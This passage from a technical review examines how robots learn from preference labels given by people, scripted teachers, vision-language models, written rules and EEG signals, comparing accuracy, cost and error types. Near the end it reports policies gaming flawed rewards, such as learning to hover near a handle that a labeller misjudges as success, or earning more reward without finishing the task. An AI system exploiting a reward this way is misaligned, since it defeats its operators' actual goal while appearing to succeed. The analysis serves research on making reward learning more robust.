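In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 12 people to find out how they compare robot motions. Each had judged 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. One participant missed a slight collision between the can and the table. Another treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure until he saw the arm pick up a fallen can, so his early and late answers followed different standards. Several found the work boring or tiring, and one called it "incredibly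 tedious".

Lyu and colleagues then built FARPLS, a labelling interface that marks collisions and other key moments, points out unusual features of each motion and shows varied pairs first. It also repeats some pairs to check whether the person is still paying attention. In a test with 42 people, half used FARPLS and half used an ordinary interface with two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

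| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Average labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Confidence in own labels (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People with the ordinary interface were less consistent but about as confident, with no statistically significant difference in confidence. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence. A labeller's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which answers to trust.

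The consistency figures give a rough estimate of random error. If a person errs with probability $e$ on each viewing, two answers about the same pair match with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. The 79% match rate with the ordinary interface implies an error rate of about 12%, and the 89% rate with FARPLS implies about 6%. By the formula for random noise, each FARPLS label is equivalent to about 1.34 ordinary labels, but it took 1.39 times as long to give. An ordinary interface could therefore offset random error just as well by collecting more labels in the same time.

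The case for FARPLS is stronger for reducing oversights, because collecting more labels doesn't help with those. Participants who used it felt better able to identify the features that mattered. But consistency on the repeated pairs doesn't measure whether they noticed more collisions, because someone who never sees a collision gives the same wrong answer both times. Lyu and colleagues evaluated only the labelling, so the effect on a trained robot is unknown.

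### People who want different things

All 12 people in the interviews put either safety or efficiency first. When such people disagree, neither side is making a mistake. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites a disagreement rate of around 25% among human labellers, and treating all of it as noise would discard some people's preferences. If 12 of 20 people prefer a fast arm and 8 prefer a gentle one, a single reward model learns a 60% preference for speed, and the arm moves fast for everyone.

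Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, train a few reward models instead, one for each group of like-minded users. Their method, PREC, uses "good" or "bad" ratings of single clips. Like REED, it first trains part of the network to predict how the robot's state will change. It then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's ratings.
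2. It retrains each reward model on its own users' ratings, giving everyone else's a small weight so that a model with few users doesn't overfit.

A few ratings can be enough to assign a user to a group. If one group's reward model gives each of a user's ten ratings an 80% chance and another's gives each 60%, the ratings are about 18 times as likely under the first model ($0.8^{10}$ against $0.6^{10}$). Pooling ratings within each group then averages out random errors without mixing opposite preferences.

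Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 users, each of whom rated 50 or 100 clips. Policies for three or five groups of users generally satisfied people better than one shared policy or 30 separate ones, and the least satisfied users also benefited. These results largely held when noise changed 16% or 28% of the ratings. Having fewer policies would also make safety checks easier, which matters for devices such as medical exoskeletons.

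However, the 30 users were programs that gave different weights to the same three qualities, such as posture, energy use and a regular gait. The noise in their answers came from B-Pref's imperfect teachers. Kim and colleagues leave tests with people and physical robots to future work. Real users may care about different qualities, and someone whose preferences fit no group would still get a policy made for others.

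### How well the scripted errors match human ones

Of B-Pref's teachers, the one that guesses on close pairs probably errs most like a person. The five people who judged gaits for DAPPER erred or gave up on close pairs but were always right on clear ones. People do make random mistakes on obvious pairs, but this may be fairly rare. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that its human annotators made mistakes 5 to 10% of the time. These mistakes did little harm in most of the video games it tested but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

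The larger mismatch is between human judgment and the ground-truth reward that the scripted teacher uses. In an example from *Preference Transformer* (2023), a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The person labelled a pair correctly by noticing which direction the robot was heading, and the scripted teacher got it wrong. The type of teacher can also change how well a method appears to work. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while two others did about as well with either.

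Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared scripted labels with crowd labels on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. Policies did better with human labels early in training and with scripted labels late in training. This would make sense if people easily recognise a promising first attempt but can't see small differences between two good gaits. Training only on pairs the annotators largely agreed about didn't meaningfully improve the policies, so discarding contested labels isn't an easy remedy.

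Metcalf and colleagues consider scripted labels good enough for developing methods and testing their components, which seems right. But scripted labels are weaker evidence that a method will tolerate a particular person's mistakes. None of B-Pref's simulated teachers gets tired, changes its standards halfway through or repeatedly misses the same collision, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simulated and human noise needs more study. A method that tolerates having 20% of its labels flipped at random may still fail with a person who makes fewer mistakes but always makes the same one.

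## Labels from machines and brain signals instead of human answers

Scripted teachers give labels without human effort, but they need the ground-truth reward, which a new task doesn't have. Several projects have tried labellers that need neither that reward nor much of a person's time. Most use a *vision-language model* (VLM), a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Others apply written rules or read a person's reactions from brain recordings. All of these labellers make mistakes, and some make the same mistake every time.

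### RL-VLM-F: a vision-language model as the teacher

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, put a VLM in the person's place in PEBBLE. The user writes a short goal, such as "to open the drawer", and the rest is automatic:

1. The computer draws two random images from the robot's stored experience. Each segment is a single image.
2. The VLM describes both images and any difference between them in achieving the goal.
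3. A second prompt contains this description and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference or the description is unsure.
4. The computer discards pairs labelled −1, trains the reward model on the rest and relabels the stored experience.

Asking for the label in a single prompt gave worse results on three of four tasks. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison gave worse results on every task. On the drawer task, the VLM probably scored most images 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere.

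The budget was up to 20,000 queries for each Meta-World task, which a person would need 17 to 28 hours to answer. On six of seven simulated tasks, policies trained on the VLM's labels did at least as well as those trained on scripted labels. The exception was folding a cloth, for which a usage quota limited the VLM to 500 queries. On Sweep Into, the VLM's labels led to better results than the scripted ones. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's reward also favours grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

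The researchers created favourable conditions in the Meta-World images by making the robot transparent, placing the camera so that the object was clearly visible, and starting the gripper close to it. On a physical robot, the arm often blocks the camera's view of the object. A single image also can't show how fast or how gently the arm moved, so this version can't teach a style of movement.

### Label accuracy by task

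In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often different models picked the right image. They used 100 pairs per task, split equally between the two possible answers. The table shows four of their ten tasks.

| Model | Drawer Open | Soccer | Sweep Into | Pass Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 84% | 87% | 87% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65% | 60% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% | 55% | 52% | 70% |
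| Gemma-3-12B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 7% | 56% | 47% | 48% |

Gemma scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, probably because it always gave the same answer. Doing so would always produce 50 right answers out of 100, while coin flips would produce exactly 50 only 8% of the time. CLIP, an older network that measures how well an image matches a text, was wrong about the drawer 93% of the time. More labels from CLIP would only reinforce the reward model's higher scores for keeping the drawer shut. These models are from 2025 or earlier and several are small, so newer ones should do better.

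Accuracy also depends on how different the two images are. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of frames from a recorded demonstration, with a prompt that encouraged them to decline when unsure. The table gives averages over up to four tasks.

| Frames apart | Declined to choose | Correct when they chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
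| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The five people who judged gaits for DAPPER showed a similar pattern. However, frames from one demonstration are probably an easy test. A robot that is still learning may close its gripper beside the handle or knock the object over, and images of these mistakes are harder to rank.

### Near misses that look like success

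Contact and depth cause some of the worst labelling errors. Seen from the front, a gripper one centimetre short of a handle looks almost the same as a gripper touching it. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from real robots, scored from 1 to 5 by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. One robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down and received the top score of 5. Another pulled a drawer open, as asked, and received a 2.

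*SOLE-R1* (2026) found that all the models it examined repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when the gripper was near the object or aligned with it but hadn't finished the task. Both studies asked for scores instead of comparisons, and the RL-VLM-F results suggest that comparisons are easier. But a model that can't detect from an image whether the gripper is touching the handle can't reliably compare two such images either.

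Other errors come from the prompt rather than the robot's behaviour. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can produce contradictory rewards for the same movement. Wu and colleagues found that the RL-VLM-F prompt led models to favour the image shown second and to mix up details of the two images. Having the model describe each image separately before comparing them largely removed both problems. Another option is to ask about each pair in both orders and drop the pairs with conflicting answers, but this would double the number of queries.

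### Mixing machine and human labels

Another approach is to ask a person only the questions that are hard for the machine. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Preference VLM* with a method called PrefVLM. A CLIP-style VLM labels every pair by how well each clip matches the task description. A filter based on RIME then sorts these labels, but sends a person some of the pairs whose labels RIME would have ignored. The person labels at most 5% of each batch, and these answers are also used to retrain part of the VLM.

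On five simulated Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels performed as well as PEBBLE with 2,000. It needed only 500 when its vision-language model had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a window before learning to open one. Giving 500 labels would take a person 25 to 42 minutes, compared with 100 to 167 minutes for 2,000.

Without the remaining human labels, the VLM's labels never led to meaningful success, even with the filter. The VLM also needed training on how the robot's actions change what the camera sees. When Ghosh and colleagues left out this training, success rose at first and then fell, apparently because the human labels covered early, clumsy behaviour and the VLM couldn't judge the better behaviour that followed.

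Another option is to train a labeller specifically for robots. *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on comparisons whose order can be inferred without human annotators. It reports accurate labels on unseen simulated tasks and instructions.

### SPEAR: machine labels on a physical arm

SPEAR, Wu and colleagues' method, tries to avoid questions the VLM will decline. A small network learns from earlier replies to predict the probability that the VLM will choose between two images, and SPEAR multiplies this by the expected information from an answer. It therefore prefers a pair that offers 0.4 bits with an 80% chance of an answer (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32) to one that offers 0.6 bits with a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). DAPPER's discriminator makes a similar prediction about people.

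To reach 30% success on a simulated drawer task, RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 queries and SPEAR needed 960. The vision-language model gave no answer to 55.5% of RL-VLM-F's queries and 29.6% of SPEAR's, which leaves 729 and 676 usable answers. SPEAR therefore needed nearly as many usable answers, and most of its savings came from having fewer unanswered queries.

The labels were also slow to produce. Each query took about 30 seconds with a large open model, so the 1,640 queries account for all of RL-VLM-F's 13.6 hours. A person taking the usual 3 to 5 seconds per answer would finish them in 82 to 137 minutes, so machine labels saved human time but slowed training in this experiment.

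Wu and colleagues also trained a physical Mobile ALOHA arm from scratch, using a smaller VLM and one fixed camera. A reward function written by a VLM guided the first movements.

| Task | Robot steps | VLM comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 18,200 | 720 |
| Open a window | 16,600 | 660 |
| Push a ball | 12,600 | 500 |

The paper reports that the arm learned all three tasks but gives no success rates. This is still one of the few cases in which a physical robot learned entirely from its own practice and automatic comparisons. However, someone had to put the object back after every 50 steps, which for the drawer meant about 364 resets over 5.6 hours of robot time. A person could have answered the 720 comparisons in 36 to 60 minutes, partly while waiting for the next reset.

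*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) avoids this practice by learning from a fixed set of recordings. A VLM labels pairs of recorded images, the resulting reward model scores every step, and the policy learns from the scored recordings.

### SPLC: written rules as the teacher

A robot that has to cross a crowd needs to reach its goal without hitting or crowding people. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, generate preferences for this task from written rules, with no person or VLM involved. Given two 15-step segments of recorded behaviour, the rules work as follows:

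1. If only one segment contains a collision, the other segment wins, with a label of 0.9.
2. Otherwise, the segment that gets further towards the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7.
3. The second label shifts slightly in favour of the segment in which the robot spent less time in pedestrians' danger zones.

A label of 0.9 means that the reward model should give the winning segment a 90% chance of being preferred. Danger shifts the label by at most 0.076, so a segment in which the robot gains one extra centimetre still wins with a label of at least 0.62, even if the robot walks through danger zones the whole time.

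Chen and colleagues generated 2,000 labels and trained policies with three existing algorithms that learn from recorded data. They then ran each policy through 500 simulated tests with six moving pedestrians. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Learning algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human-labelled preferences | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
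| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

With IQL, SPLC beats human labels by seven tests out of 500, which could be luck. The gap is large with the other two algorithms. In a demonstration, a physical TurtleBot4 running the policy trained with IQL reached its target among five pedestrians, but Chen and colleagues report no success rate.

The method largely returns to the hand-written reward. An engineer decides what matters and in what order, so the robot can't learn a preference that the rules omit, such as not walking between two people who are talking. All the information in the labels comes from collisions, progress and danger zones, although Chen and colleagues argue that comparing whole segments lets the reward model pick up subtler social behaviour.

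The engineer's choice of label values still determines how much a collision counts relative to progress, even though ranking doesn't require stating how many metres of progress a collision is worth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.9 for avoiding a collision corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the two scores, and a label of 0.7 for making more progress corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Avoiding a collision is therefore worth about 2.6 times as much as making more progress, however large or small the difference in progress is.

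The comparison with human labels also favours SPLC, because the tests measure arrivals, collisions and time, which are nearly the same things the rules reward. The people who gave the labels may have cared about something else. Written rules are a sensible way to produce a reward for every step when everyone agrees on the criteria, but they don't show what pedestrians want from a robot.

### Reading a reaction from brain recordings

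When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an *error-related potential*, which electroencephalography (EEG) can record through electrodes on the scalp. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis at Korea University, uses this response as a reward, so the person only has to watch the robot.

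A small neural network, the *decoder*, takes two seconds of EEG and estimates the probability $p$ that the person saw an error. The reward for that moment is $1-p$, so an 80% chance of an error gives a reward of 0.2. This reward is a rating of a single moment instead of a comparison. The robot also receives ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

The recordings came from 12 people, and the decoder's accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%. Kim tested it on people whose data it hadn't been trained on, so a new user might not need a long calibration session. The robot was a simulated Kinova arm that had to carry a can past four obstacles. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback, 54% with a detailed hand-written reward, and 0% when it was only rewarded for success and penalised for collisions. Success rates with EEG feedback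 and the detailed reward varied widely, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points.

The 12 people's EEG came from an earlier experiment with a different robot task, and the software replayed it during training. Because none of them saw this simulated arm, a program had to decide when it was making a mistake and which recording to play. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that the signal captures what a person dislikes about this robot's movements. In real use, the EEG response might also appear when the robot does something unexpected but harmless.

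### Mistakes that repeat

The argument for machine labels is that quantity can make up for lower accuracy. If errors are random, a label with 80% accuracy is worth 0.36 error-free labels, by the formula for random noise. At that accuracy, the 20,000 queries in RL-VLM-F would be worth 7,200 error-free labels if the VLM answered them all, far more than a person could give in an afternoon.

Some results support this view. RL-VLM-F matched scripted labels on most of its tasks. In the SPEAR experiments, it averaged a success rate of 65.1%, compared with 51.4% for PEBBLE with an error-free scripted teacher. But the two methods also chose their questions differently. PEBBLE was probably a weak baseline here too, because it opened the window only 5% of the time, whereas Park and colleagues saw it succeed about half the time with 400 queries.

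Averaging can't remove errors that a labeller repeats. Suppose a labeller is always wrong about grippers that hover just in front of a handle but right about everything else, for an accuracy of 80%. Training favours behaviour that earns a high reward, so the policy can learn to hover. As hovering fills more of the stored experience, the labeller's accuracy falls below 80%, although the labeller hasn't changed. New answers can correct a reward model that has generalised wrongly from earlier labels, but they can't correct an error that the labeller keeps making. A policy can't exploit random errors in this way, because the robot's behaviour doesn't make them more likely. People also repeat some errors, for example when the camera hides a collision, but they can walk around the robot and look again.

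Several experiments have produced this kind of failure. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a VLM's judgement of success earned more and more reward but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* reports that policies rewarded by general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in this way. Its own model, built for robot tasks, more often failed by giving scores too flat or noisy to learn from. This failure is safer because the operator can see that the robot hasn't learned anything.

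PrefVLM's tests are further evidence that repeated labeling errors can do damage. Ghosh and colleagues found that filtering the labels amplified the VLM's errors. If the VLM makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns it as a general pattern, and the filter may then throw out correct labels instead of wrong ones. The tests didn't compare random and repeated errors at the same accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from repetition.

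Researchers have tried to limit the effect of labeling errors by changing how the robot uses the labels. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a VLM's preferences between recorded clips. This avoids the errors a reward model would add, but the VLM's errors still affect the policy.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use the labels only as hints. The robot receives a true reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus

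$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is a score between 0 and 0.9 learned from the VLM's preferences, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. Suppose the VLM overrates hovering, so that $\Phi$ is 0.8 there and 0.2 further away, and let $\gamma = 0.99$. Moving in to hover earns 0.59 once, and each further step of hovering costs 0.008. If the learned score were the reward itself, hovering would earn 0.8 at every step.

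Over a whole attempt, the hints add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, whatever route the robot takes, so they can change how quickly the robot finds the best policy but not which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko tested this in simulation with small VLMs, one of which chose the second image in at least 80% of its labels. Labels close to chance accuracy harmed RL-VLM-F but not their method. This protection depends on a reliable signal of success, which someone has to provide with a sensor or by watching the robot. The method also doesn't help with preferences about how the robot should move, because the hints can't change which of two successful movements is better.
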